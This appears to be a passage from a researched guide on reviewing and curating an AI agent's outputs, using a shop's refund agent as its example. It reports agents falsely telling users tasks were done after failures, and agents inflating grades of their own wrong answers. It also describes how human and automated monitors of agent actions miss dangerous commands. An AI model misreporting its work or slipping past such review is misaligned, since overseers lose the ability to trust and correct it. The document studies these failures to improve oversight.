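Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they can be critical. A researcher has to know which proposals are bad to measure how often people wrongly approve them.

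Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Reviewers like these would barely improve the refund log. Even if they approved every sound refund, they would also approve 86.4% of the unsound ones, so 73% of the approved refunds would be sound, compared with 70% with no review.

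Staff who are responsible for the shop's money would probably do better than the testers, who worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support making automated review the default. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss on these grounds, so the shop has reason to log how many cases a reviewer had already handled that day.

Clover tested attention in a similar way, by sometimes suggesting a deliberately wrong line, such as one that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones (rank correlation 0.73). Part of that link is automatic, since a student who accepts everything also accepts the planted errors, but it does show that frequent accepters weren't simply getting better suggestions. Students who looked at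 suggestions for longer accepted fewer wrong lines, but the correlation was only −0.26, which could be chance in a group of 55. A very short review time is a reason to check an approval, but a reviewer can spend a long time on a case without understanding it.

Attentive reviewers also miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology company supervised a web-browsing agent. On one task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A new group of twelve found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted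 wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The groups were small, but the result suggests that reviewers' stated confidence should not be used to decide which approvals to trust.

Sometimes a reviewer can't judge an action from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 problem reports. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains. A refund screen that showed only an internal adjustment code would have the same problem.

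### Acceptance as a target

A high approval rate can be a poor goal even when reviewers make no mistakes. GitHub originally tuned its code-completion tool, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which developers accept easily but which save them little work. GitHub also began to measure how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. The broader set of measures needed correction too, because an early version of the model trained by reward and penalty wrote overlong completions padded with comments.

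The refund agent could raise its approval rate by proposing only small, obvious refunds and passing every difficult complaint to staff. The shop should therefore track the share of complaints the agent resolves as well as the share of its proposals that reviewers approve. It can also borrow GitHub's retention measure by checking a month later whether staff have reversed or added to each refund.

### What a rejection leaves out

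If the reviewer had rejected the $40 kettle refund without comment, the agent could not have determined whether the reviewer objected to the amount, a missing photograph or the tone of the reply. The reviewer might also have been wrong. If reviewers see 700 sound refunds and 300 unsound ones, and approve 95% of the sound refunds and 40% of the unsound ones, they reject 215 in total, of which 35 are sound.

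In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an explanation helps. Their test gives a model up to K attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. One set of tasks required specialist knowledge, and a grader checked each answer against a rubric, a list of requirements. The researchers pooled results from five models on 30 tasks each and counted how many of the requirements missed in a model's first answer were met in its best later answer.

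| Feedback after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| None; each attempt starts afresh | 36.5% |
| "Failed", with no details | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

On these tasks, neither a bare rejection nor a detailed critique from a model that didn't know the standard was more useful than trying again. In coding, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more problems when it learned only that its previous code had failed than when it made independent attempts. Two weaker models changed by at most 3.3 points with the same feedback. Sonnet 4.6 improved because it could often work out the fault for itself, which an agent can't do when the standard is an unwritten house rule.

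These experiments tested retries at a single task, so they don't measure how well a reason carries over to later complaints. They do suggest that a rejection should state the rule behind it. In Microsoft's invented example, an agent refunds the $129.99 list price of a discounted product, and the reviewer comments that the refund should be $79.99, which is what the customer actually paid. That comment gives both the correct amount and the rule. To keep reviewers' effort low, Microsoft recommends a short menu of reasons with an optional comment. Developers who copy its sample code should change the filter for well-explained rejections, because it removes only entries marked "other" that lack a substantial comment and lets through rejections with no reason at all.

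Unlike a reason, a corrected output also preserves the parts that the reviewer left alone, such as the unedited sentences of a refund reply. This can help with a problem that Yen and colleagues found, where some revisions dealt with every point in the feedback but failed because they broke a requirement that the earlier answer had met.

### Outcomes nobody sees

A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions being studied determine which outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it while helping a small-loans company test an automated system. If an officer had granted a loan that the system would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see which decision was right.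 It had no such record for loans that officers had refused but the system would have granted. Similar approved loans were an unreliable guide, because officers might have acted on impressions they hadn't written down.

The same gap appears when the shop tests a new version of its agent on old complaints. Suppose the new version would pay 800 of the logged refunds, of which reviewers approved 740 and rejected 60. Of the 740 approved, 650 turned out to be sound. The share of the new version's refunds that are sound could then be anywhere from 81%, if none of the rejected 60 were sound, to 89%, if all of them were. The shop can't narrow that range using the log, and the range widens as the new agent departs further from past decisions.

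Refunds are easier than loans in one respect, because a policy expert can often tell from the file whether a rejected refund was sound. The shop should therefore regrade a random sample of rejections as well as approvals. The file doesn't show whether the customer would have bought from the shop again, but differences between reviewers can help with that. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that some decision-makers approve cases that others would refuse, although exact answers require strong assumptions. If the software assigns complaints to reviewers at random and logs who decided each one, the lenient reviewers' approvals show what happens after the kind of refund that strict reviewers reject.

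Reviewers can approve only the actions that the agent proposes. If the agent always offers money, a replacement lid for the kettle will appear in the log only when a reviewer writes it in. Asking the agent for two different proposals on some complaints, as Airbnb's pilot did with its suggested replies, would show reviewers more alternatives.

### Using a model as the reviewer

A model reviewer costs less than a human one and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the human testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it had allowed.

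Those commands were clearly dangerous, and the automated reviewer did less well on subtler cases. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

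Blocking dangerous commands is also a different job from choosing which answers to save as examples, because an answer can look safe and still be wrong, such as a refund that is $20 too high. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that grade their own past answers and reuse the ones they rate highly. On factual questions, the agents marked 31% of their wrong answers as correct with Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% with GPT-5.4 and 54% with GPT-5.4-mini.

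The researchers call this loop the Echo Gap. Let U be the true value of a stored case, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let r be the score the agent gave it. The scoring error is b = r − U. The Echo Gap exists when, among wrong cases, b is positive on average and the most overrated cases have the most influence on later work. That influence can come from a search that favours high scores, or from showing the score beside the case, which leads the agent to trust the case more.

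The obvious remedy is to have a second checker regrade the cases. Suppose the checker gives a score V, with its own error v = V − U, and the software moves each stored score a fraction α of the way towards V. The new error is

(1 − α)b + αv

If the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent, v equals b and the new error is still b, whatever the value of α. Asadolahi and colleagues therefore require that the checker track the truth and that its errors be unrelated to the agent's. They call this the Error-Independence Assumption and describe it as necessary, but their algebra shows that a checker whose errors partly follow the agent's can still reduce the spread of scoring errors by a smaller amount.

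In their test, the checker's source of information mattered more than its capability. Across 300 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation between the stored score and the truth was 0.22. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32. A majority vote of three GPT-5.4 models produced only 0.21, because the stronger judges tended to make the same mistakes. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

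The researchers then tried a correction on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. With memory, the agent saw the four most similar past cases for each question. It answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory and averaged 54.0% over two runs with self-graded memory, so even a contaminated store helped a little. With corrected scores it averaged 56.9%. The correction lowered the score of any stored query that crashed, timed out, gave unstable results, returned nothing, or searched for a name that did not appear in the question, so it didn't need the right answers. Nine out of ten of the queries it flagged were wrong.

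The agent's self-grading passed 90% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, and Asadolahi and colleagues estimate that the agent would err 32% of the time if its trusted examples contained no mistakes. At those rates, the purity formula predicts that 28% of the trusted cases would be wrong, but the actual share was 42%. They attribute the difference to a feedback loop in which wrong examples produced further wrong answers that then entered the store. Their model of this loop predicts 45%.

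Human reviewers can also repeat the agent's errors. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of the damage clause will misread the clause the same way, much as the aquarium testers' colleagues in later trials trusted a process that sounded reasonable. Anthropic guards against this by hiding the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The shop can give its staff the order record and the policy text directly. It can also check, independently of the agent and the reviewer, whether the refund exceeds what the customer paid, whether the order belongs to that customer, and whether the shop has already refunded the item.

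## Choosing which decisions become exemplars

With one reviewer per refund, the shop has 785 approved cases, 665 of them sound. It can build an exemplar set from them in six steps: admit the cases that are good enough, remove near-duplicates, check that the set covers every type of complaint, choose a format for each case, decide when cases expire, and save the result as a numbered version. The first step matters because agents tend to copy the cases in their prompts, including the wrong ones.

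### How much an admission rule helps

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested agents under different rules for which of their own past work to store. The three agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital patients' health records, one planned a car's path through 2,000 driving scenes, and one identified the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic. For each new task, the software retrieved one to four similar stored cases and put them in the prompt.

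Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored cases and worked under four policies: keeping the memory fixed, adding every result, adding only results that a language model judged acceptable, and adding only results that passed a strict check.

| Admission policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
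| Model filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict filter | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The paper describes the strict filter as human evaluation, but software alone applied it, by comparing each result with the known right answer. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a set built from their approvals would probably do less well.

A poor filter can still be useful. On the health records, the model filter admitted about 1,780 results, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at most 42% of the admitted results were right. The agent was still almost twice as accurate as it was with the fixed memory. In the driving test, however, it did worse with the model filter than with the fixed memory, whose 180 cases all came from correct driving data. If the shop's staff have already written a few dozen good examples, the shop should check that the agent does better with approved cases added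 than with those examples alone.

### Why agents copy stored cases

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call *experience-following*. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved case, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. As the memory grew, the software found closer matches and the agent copied more. The same pattern appeared with two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

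Experience-following could make the refund agent more consistent. If the software retrieves the kettle case for a dented toaster on both Monday and Thursday, the agent will probably propose refunding half the price both times. Xiong and colleagues compared outputs across similar tasks and didn't repeat the same task, so the effect on consistency between runs is an inference from their result.

The agent copies a wrongly approved output in the same way, so wrong cases can multiply, as they did in Asadolahi and colleagues' self-graded memory. To measure this, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with the same retrieved scenes but replaced each stored path with the correct one. When the agent stored everything or used the model filter, it fell further behind this corrected version over time. With the strict filter, it started behind, caught up, and slightly overtook the corrected version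 after about 2,000 tasks.

### Requiring a second approval

The shop could add a refund to the example set only if two reviewers approve it without seeing each other's decision. Suppose each approves 95% of sound refunds and 40% of unsound ones, and their mistakes are independent. Both will approve 0.95² × 700 ≈ 632 sound refunds and 0.4² × 300 = 48 unsound ones. Compared with using one reviewer, this removes 72 unsound refunds and 33 sound ones, so the set shrinks from 785 cases to 680 and the share of sound cases rises from 85% to 93%.

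In practice, reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, because some unsound refunds are harder to spot than others. Suppose 150 of the unsound refunds are obvious, and each reviewer approves 10% of them. The other 150 are unsound because of a clause that is easy to miss, and each reviewer approves 70% of those. Each reviewer still approves 40% of the unsound refunds overall, but both now approve 0.1² × 150 + 0.7² × 150 = 75 of them, so 89% of the examples in the set are sound.

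More generally, if each reviewer approves a share b of the unsound refunds, and their decisions on those refunds have correlation ρ, the share that both approve is

b² + ρb(1 − b)

With b = 0.4, this is 16% when ρ is 0 and 25% in the example above, where ρ is 0.375. When ρ is 1, it is 40%, so the second reviewer removes no false approvals. The shop can lower the correlation by showing the second reviewer the order record and the policy text instead of the agent's summary. The second review can happen after payment, so customers don't have to wait for it, and the shop can limit it to cases it wants in the set.

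An answer can also be right for the wrong reason. *Hippo* (2026) describes a web agent that was asked which of a user's projects on GitLab, a code-hosting site, had more than 100 stars. The correct answer was "N/A", and from this accepted answer the software stored a lesson to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent then retrieved the lesson for three related tasks where qualifying projects did exist. It answered "N/A" each time and failed all eight attempts at each task. In a later version, the model that wrote the lessons could no longer see the reference answer, and the software excluded lucky successes. The new lesson explained how to sort the projects and check their stars, and the agent passed all 24 attempts. Because the developers made both changes at once, it's unclear which one mattered.

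A refund can also be right by luck, so the admission rule should require the trajectory to show that the agent opened the order and the relevant policy clause. Software can check this. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes combining such simple rules with a single judgement by a language model, which makes it easier to audit why the system kept an item. In its tests on memories of conversations, the type of content was the most influential factor. For the shop, that might mean giving a reviewer's correction more weight than a customer's unverified claim.

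### Removing near-duplicates and filling gaps

The 680 admitted cases might include 200 almost identical complaints about parcels that never arrived. The shop can delete many of them. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that the software had seldom or never retrieved in a recent period. With the strict filter, the health-records memory shrank from 1,012 cases to 302 while accuracy stayed at 39%, and the driving memory shrank from 1,178 to 467 with no change in success. But the shop should be careful with this method, because it could delete the only example of a rare complaint.

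Comparing cases directly is safer. Two refunds are duplicates if they match on every fact the policy depends on and have the same outcome. Complaints about a cracked kettle that works and a cracked kettle that doesn't may be nearly identical, but the shop should keep both cases because together they show which fact changes the refund. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), which describes a memory for tool-using agents, has a similar rule for lessons. A model merges two lessons if they prescribe the same behaviour under the same conditions, and keeps them apart if they call for different actions or apply at different stages of a decision.

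The shop should also drop any case that closely resembles one of its 50 test complaints. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, recommends testing whether stored procedures transfer to other tasks, because success on near-duplicates can come from a shortcut that works nowhere else.

Random selection can miss rare types of case. If 12 of the 680 cases concern damaged products that still work, a random sample of 50 will contain fewer than one of them on average. The shop can instead list every combination of complaint type and outcome that the policy allows, and require two or three cases for each. For complaints that the agent always gets wrong, staff may have to write the examples by hand.

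Leaving this check to the agent can be slow. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model chose which solved puzzles to keep. The puzzles came in six types, and the model had seen 568 examples before its store contained all six.

### Whole trajectories or distilled rules

The shop can store the kettle case as a full trajectory or have a model reduce it to a rule, such as "refund half the price if the damaged product still works". A rule uses less of the prompt and applies to other products as well as kettles. But the model has to pick which details of the case mattered, and it may pick the wrong ones.

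Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared the two forms using three open-weight models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. Over ten rounds, each agent attempted 50 training tasks per round and updated its memory, and the researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table gives average success after the last round.

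| What the agent kept | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and rules | 49.3% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

In the last arrangement, the agent retrieved similar trajectories for each task and either used them directly or had a model write guidance from them, which it discarded after the task. In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues kept the guidance for later tasks. Success on the household tasks fell from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama-4-Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next. Guidance that helps with the task it was written for can therefore reduce success on later tasks.

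Zhang and colleagues found that repeated rewriting can spoil rules even when every source case is correct. They chose 19 visual reasoning puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory, then gave it the correct solutions to turn into rules. The model still solved every puzzle when it wrote the rules in one pass over all the solutions, but its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it revised them after each puzzle. In ten repeats on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy also fell, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5%.

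To find the cause, the researchers restricted what the model could do at each update. Final accuracy on a longer stream of puzzles was 43.2% when the model could rewrite its rules freely, and 64.0% when it could add and delete rules but not edit them. When it could only add rules, accuracy was 50.0% if it saw the earlier rules while writing and 70.0% if it didn't. Keeping the raw trajectories gave 76.6%. Editing old rules and seeing them while writing new ones both seem to have lowered accuracy, and the model lost some information as soon as it wrote the first rule.

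The results don't all favour trajectories. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks across simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one rule-writing method and at most 70% with trajectories. When Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%. Wang and colleagues gave an agent ready-made rules for 30 AppWorld tasks. It succeeded on 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. Rules can help if someone checks them, and the shop can check them against its written policy.

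### How a deleted error can return

Deleting a bad rule may not remove the error. Suppose a model wrongly concludes from a few cases that a photograph of the damage entitles the customer to a full refund. The agent follows this rule for a month, and reviewers approve some of the refunds. The shop then deletes the rule, but the approved refunds stay in the log. The next time a model derives rules from the log, it finds photographs followed by full refunds and may write the same rule again.

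Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. They flagged stored rules as suspect if tasks that retrieved them succeeded less often. They then examined the rules a model derived from runs with those suspect rules in the prompt. In most of the six settings, the derived rules were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. The evidence is weak, because harder tasks could explain the pattern and they don't report how many rules were in each group. A rule could plausibly shape an approved case that then gives rise to another rule, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

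Discarding guidance after each task doesn't fully prevent this, since the guidance still affects the trajectories the agent keeps. The shop can record which rules and exemplars were in the prompt for every run. When it deletes a rule, it can then find the approvals the rule influenced and have someone regrade them before they enter a new set.

### Keeping each rule with its source

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, keep rules but link each one to the run it came from. Their system, WikiTrace, stores a short rule, a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and the full trajectory. The agent starts with all the rules in its prompt. Its instructions are to open a rule's source run if the rule lacks detail, conflicts with another rule or comes from a failed run.

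Across eight sets of tasks, agents averaged 79.5 points without memory, 87.0 with the rules alone and 90.2 with the linked sources. In 6.5% of cases with the rules alone and 4.5% with the linked sources, an agent failed a task that it usually solved without memory. The extra reading made each task cost 1.17 times as much.

Some of the improvement may come from the instructions. Even when agents never opened a source run, they did better than agents that had only the rules, and they relied on fewer rules. The advantage was small on the customer-service tasks, which most resemble the refund agent's work. Agents scored 86.8 on these tasks without memory, 85.1 with only the rules and 88.2 with linked sources, and these gaps are no larger than the variation between trials. The links are still worth having in a refund system, because staff can use them to check a rule even if the agent doesn't.

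### Edits, rejections and disagreements

An edited case should enter the set with the reviewer's version as its output. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that people sometimes improve an answer only partly, so an edit shows that the new version is better than the old one, but not that it is good. A corrected refund amount is easy to check against the policy, but a lightly edited letter of apology may need a second look.

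Edited cases also cause a problem when exemplars include the agent's whole trajectory. In the kettle case, the agent's steps led to $40, so they don't support the reviewer's $20 refund. The shop can store just the complaint, the relevant facts, the $20 refund and the reviewer's reason, or ask someone to correct the steps.

Rejected cases can show the agent what to avoid, if the log records why they were rejected. In one mode, Wang and colleagues' system retrieves up to five failed runs and one success on a similar task, and a model compares them to write warnings. Lee and colleagues found that lessons from failed runs improved scores. However, agents given only those lessons, without the runs they came from, were more likely to fail tasks they could normally solve. The shop should regrade rejections before using them, because some of the rejected refunds were sound. It should also label the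 rejected cases clearly and store them apart from the approved ones, or the agent may copy them.

When two reviewers have decided similar complaints differently, someone should first check whether the facts differ. Perhaps one kettle worked and the other didn't, and both decisions were right. If the facts are the same, the person responsible for the policy should choose between the decisions, and neither case should enter the set until then. WikiTrace's agent resolved one such conflict by itself. A rule from a failed run in a crafting game forbade a procedure that another rule recommended, so the agent opened the successful run and saw that the procedure worked. Reviewers can't settle a dispute this way from a refund log, because both trajectories end in an approval and a payment.

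### When cases expire

An exemplar can become wrong when the policy or one of the agent's tools changes. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on calendar, task-list and mail tools whose interfaces had changed without notice. In one set of tests, a number kept its range but changed its meaning, and the documentation didn't explain it. With no earlier experience, agents succeeded on 63% of tasks. They succeeded on 100% after completing a similar task with the current tool, but on 23% after completing one with the old version.

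Agents with outdated experience did better when the tool's definition in the prompt listed the new field or value, but they still succeeded only 49% of the time. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, they told the user the task was done. If the shop's refund tool switched from dollars to cents, an agent following old exemplars might pay the kettle's owner 20 cents and report a $20 refund.

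*Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) found no such harm in a much smaller experiment. A stored routine recommended adding up the cheapest item in each category, but a small model still chose correctly when a discount made another combination cheaper. Each prompt contained all the prices and discounts, and Cao ran each test only once. Putting the full current policy in the prompt may reduce the damage from old exemplars, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the shop shouldn't depend on it. Xu and colleagues also found that telling agents about an update barely helped, so the shop should remove or correct the old cases.

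Models often fail to notice on their own that a stored fact is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best of nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the test questions correctly. When both remarks concerned the same fact, Gemini scored 92% on questions about whether the old fact still held, but 30% on requests that assumed it did. Customers make such requests too, for example "You refund half for dents, so please send my $15."

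Chao and colleagues got better results by reassessing old entries when new information arrived. Their prototype labels each affected entry as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The test scenarios concern facts about individual users, so these scores don't predict how well an agent would handle company policy. The same labels would still suit the refund set. When the shop changes its damage clause, it can suspend every exemplar that cites the clause and have someone label each one. It should also check related cases, such as those about return postage, because one change can affect other rules.

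Poor results can also help identify cases to delete. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record once the software had retrieved it at least five times and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. When they used the strict check to score those tasks, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on the health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on the network attacks. When they used the model filter instead, accuracy on the network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The shop should therefore base such deletions on audited refunds, since ordinary approvals contain too many mistakes.

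### Versioning the set

Each release of the exemplar set should have a number, a list of its cases, and the policy and tool versions they apply to. If the log records the set's version for every run, the team can tell whether a change in the agent's behaviour began with a new release. The team can also go back to the previous release if something goes wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in agents, reports that developers build skill libraries to make skills easy to accumulate and reuse, and that almost no system rechecks a stored procedure when an agent reuses it.

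Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to release an updated example set occasionally than to update it after every decision. The shop might collect new cases for a month, rebuild any rules from the original trajectories without showing the model the old rules, and run the candidate set on its 50 test complaints before using it. An urgent policy change shouldn't wait for the next release, so staff need a way to withdraw a single case immediately.

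## Showing approved outputs in the prompt

Once the shop has an exemplar set, its software can search the set for the cases closest to each new complaint and put them in the agent's prompt. How much this helps depends on which cases the software finds, how many it shows, and how it lays them out.

### One request through LLManager

Suppose a shop uses LLManager, LangChain's approval program, to handle refund requests, and a customer asks for the full $30 back on a dented toaster. LLManager searches past requests using the text of the new one and retrieves ten similar requests, each with its final answer and explanation. It adds lessons from earlier corrections and any criteria the shop has written for approving and rejecting requests. The model is first told to write a report that reasons about the request without deciding it. In a second call, the model receives the report with the same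 examples and lessons, and gives an answer.

The program then waits for a reviewer. Say the model recommends the full refund. The reviewer changes the answer to a refusal and explains that the toaster still works, so the customer is due only half. LLManager stores the request with the corrected answer and explanation so that later searches can find it. Whenever the reviewer corrects something, even just the explanation, the program also has a model examine the mistake and write a lesson for future prompts. Explanations matter because bad reasoning that led to the right answer this time may fail next time. If the reviewer accepts the answer unchanged, the program stores the case but writes no lesson, and if nobody responds, it stores nothing.

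The lessons need closer supervision than the examples. By default LLManager only adds lessons, and the model receives the existing ones when it writes a new one, which lowered accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments. A bad lesson can affect many more requests than a bad example, so someone at the shop should check each new lesson against the policy before the agent gets it.

### Finding similar cases

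To search by meaning, the software uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how close two lists a and b are is their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common. The software computes a list for each stored request once, computes another for the new request, and returns the k cases with the highest scores.

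Complaints with very similar scores can still need different refunds, as with the cracked kettle that works and the one that doesn't. The shop can limit the search to cases that match on the facts the policy depends on. But those facts may not be available until the agent looks up the order or asks the customer, so a single search at the start can retrieve the wrong cases.

The agent in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) searches its stored trajectories at every step. It first looks for trajectories with a similar goal, and on long tasks it adds its plan to the query. At each later step it also uses its latest reasoning. It takes the most similar moment from each of the best matches, along with up to five steps around that moment. A refund agent built this way could retrieve one set of cases when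 it reads the complaint and another when it learns that the kettle still works.

### How much stored successes help

Sarukkai and colleagues started with a GPT-4o-mini agent and a few human-written trajectories. As the agent worked through training tasks, the software added each successful trajectory to the store. The researchers then tested the agent on separate tasks from ALFWorld (household chores described in text), InterCode-SQL (questions about databases) and Wordcraft (a game of combining elements to make new ones). The table gives average success over five runs.

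| Example store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, human-written | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| All successes added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| With selection of whole stores | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| With selection of single trajectories | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| With both kinds of selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |

On ALFWorld, adding successes helped about as much as switching to the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with the fixed examples. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 training tasks, which raised success from 73% to 84%. The next 3,400 added five points. The shop's 680 admitted cases could therefore be plenty, but its reviewers make mistakes, while these benchmarks checked every success automatically.

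To select whole stores, the researchers ran five agents in parallel, each with its own store. After 10 tasks, and again each time the number of tasks doubled, they replaced the worst-performing store with a copy of the best. They judged whole stores because an example's value depends partly on what the others cover. Used alone, the method added two points on ALFWorld but nothing on the other benchmarks.

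To select single trajectories, they scored each one by how often it contributed to successful runs:

Q = Σ oᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

The sums run over the tasks in which the software retrieved the trajectory. The count fᵢ is how many times it did so during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the software retrieved the kettle case four times during a complaint that ended in the right refund, and once during each of two that ended in the wrong one, its score would be 4/6, or 0.67. Trajectories used in fewer than three tasks received the average success rate as a neutral score. For each training task, the researchers kept only the successful trajectory with the highest score. This gave the largest gain on Wordcraft, eight points.

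A useful case can get a low score if the software retrieves it mainly for hard complaints, so the shop should compare scores only among cases of the same complaint type.

### Why the first cases matter

When Sarukkai and colleagues repeated the same collection procedure, some runs produced better stores of examples than others. By chance, each agent has different early successes. Those examples steer it towards particular solutions, which are then added to the store. The researchers conclude that early luck, good or bad, can have an outsized effect on long-term performance.

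Their final results support this only weakly. On InterCode-SQL, the reported spread between runs was one percentage point at the end of training, the same as for the agent whose examples never changed. A test on Wordcraft is more persuasive, because an agent that started with an empty store never caught up with one that started with a handful of human-written examples, even after 4,000 training tasks. The shop should therefore have its policy expert write or check the first few dozen cases, before the agent's own outputs fill the set.

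### How many cases to show

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing examples for a GPT-4o agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The agent first attempted the 147 training tasks repeatedly, using its earlier successes as examples, until it had correct trajectories for 141 of them. The test then used 168 new tasks, in groups of three variants of the same scenario.

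| Trajectories in the prompt | Tasks solved | Scenarios with all three variants solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One fixed, human-written | 50.6% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One at random | 58.9% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| The most similar one | 64.0% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two, chosen as a set | 65.8% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

One similar trajectory added 29 points over no example and 13 over the fixed, human-written one. (The paper's introduction gives the second gain as 16 points, which doesn't match its results.) Similarity accounts for only 5 of those 13 points, because a random trajectory from the agent's own successes beat the human-written one by 8. The researchers describe the human-written trajectory as simplified, so it may have left out steps that the agent needed to see. Hand-written exemplars for the refund agent should include the order lookup and the policy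 search as well as the amount.

The software chooses two trajectories as a set by looking for a pair that together cover the parts of the request. If a customer complains of a late parcel with a cracked kettle inside, the best pair is one case about lateness and one about damage. Ranking each case separately might return two about damage. With set selection, the agent solved only 0.9 percentage points more tasks than with separate ranking by the same similarity measure, but the share of scenarios in which it solved all three variants rose from 50.0% to 53.6%. Set selection also made the agent more likely to solve a task on repeated runs than the fixed example did.

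The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar work. On 417 harder tasks involving apps that appeared in none of the examples, the agent solved 38.7% with two selected trajectories and 33.6% with the fixed one. Selected examples should therefore help the shop less with a new kind of complaint than with familiar ones.

Long examples are expensive because the agent sends the whole prompt to the model again at every step. Each additional trajectory added about 100,000 tokens per task, and using two instead of one raised the cost by 40%. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tried adding short snippets of trajectories. At each step, the software searched the stored trajectories for up to two similar thoughts and put each matching step, along with the one after it, at the end of the prompt. Snippets generally helped at little cost, but they did not improve results when the agent already had two well-chosen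 trajectories.

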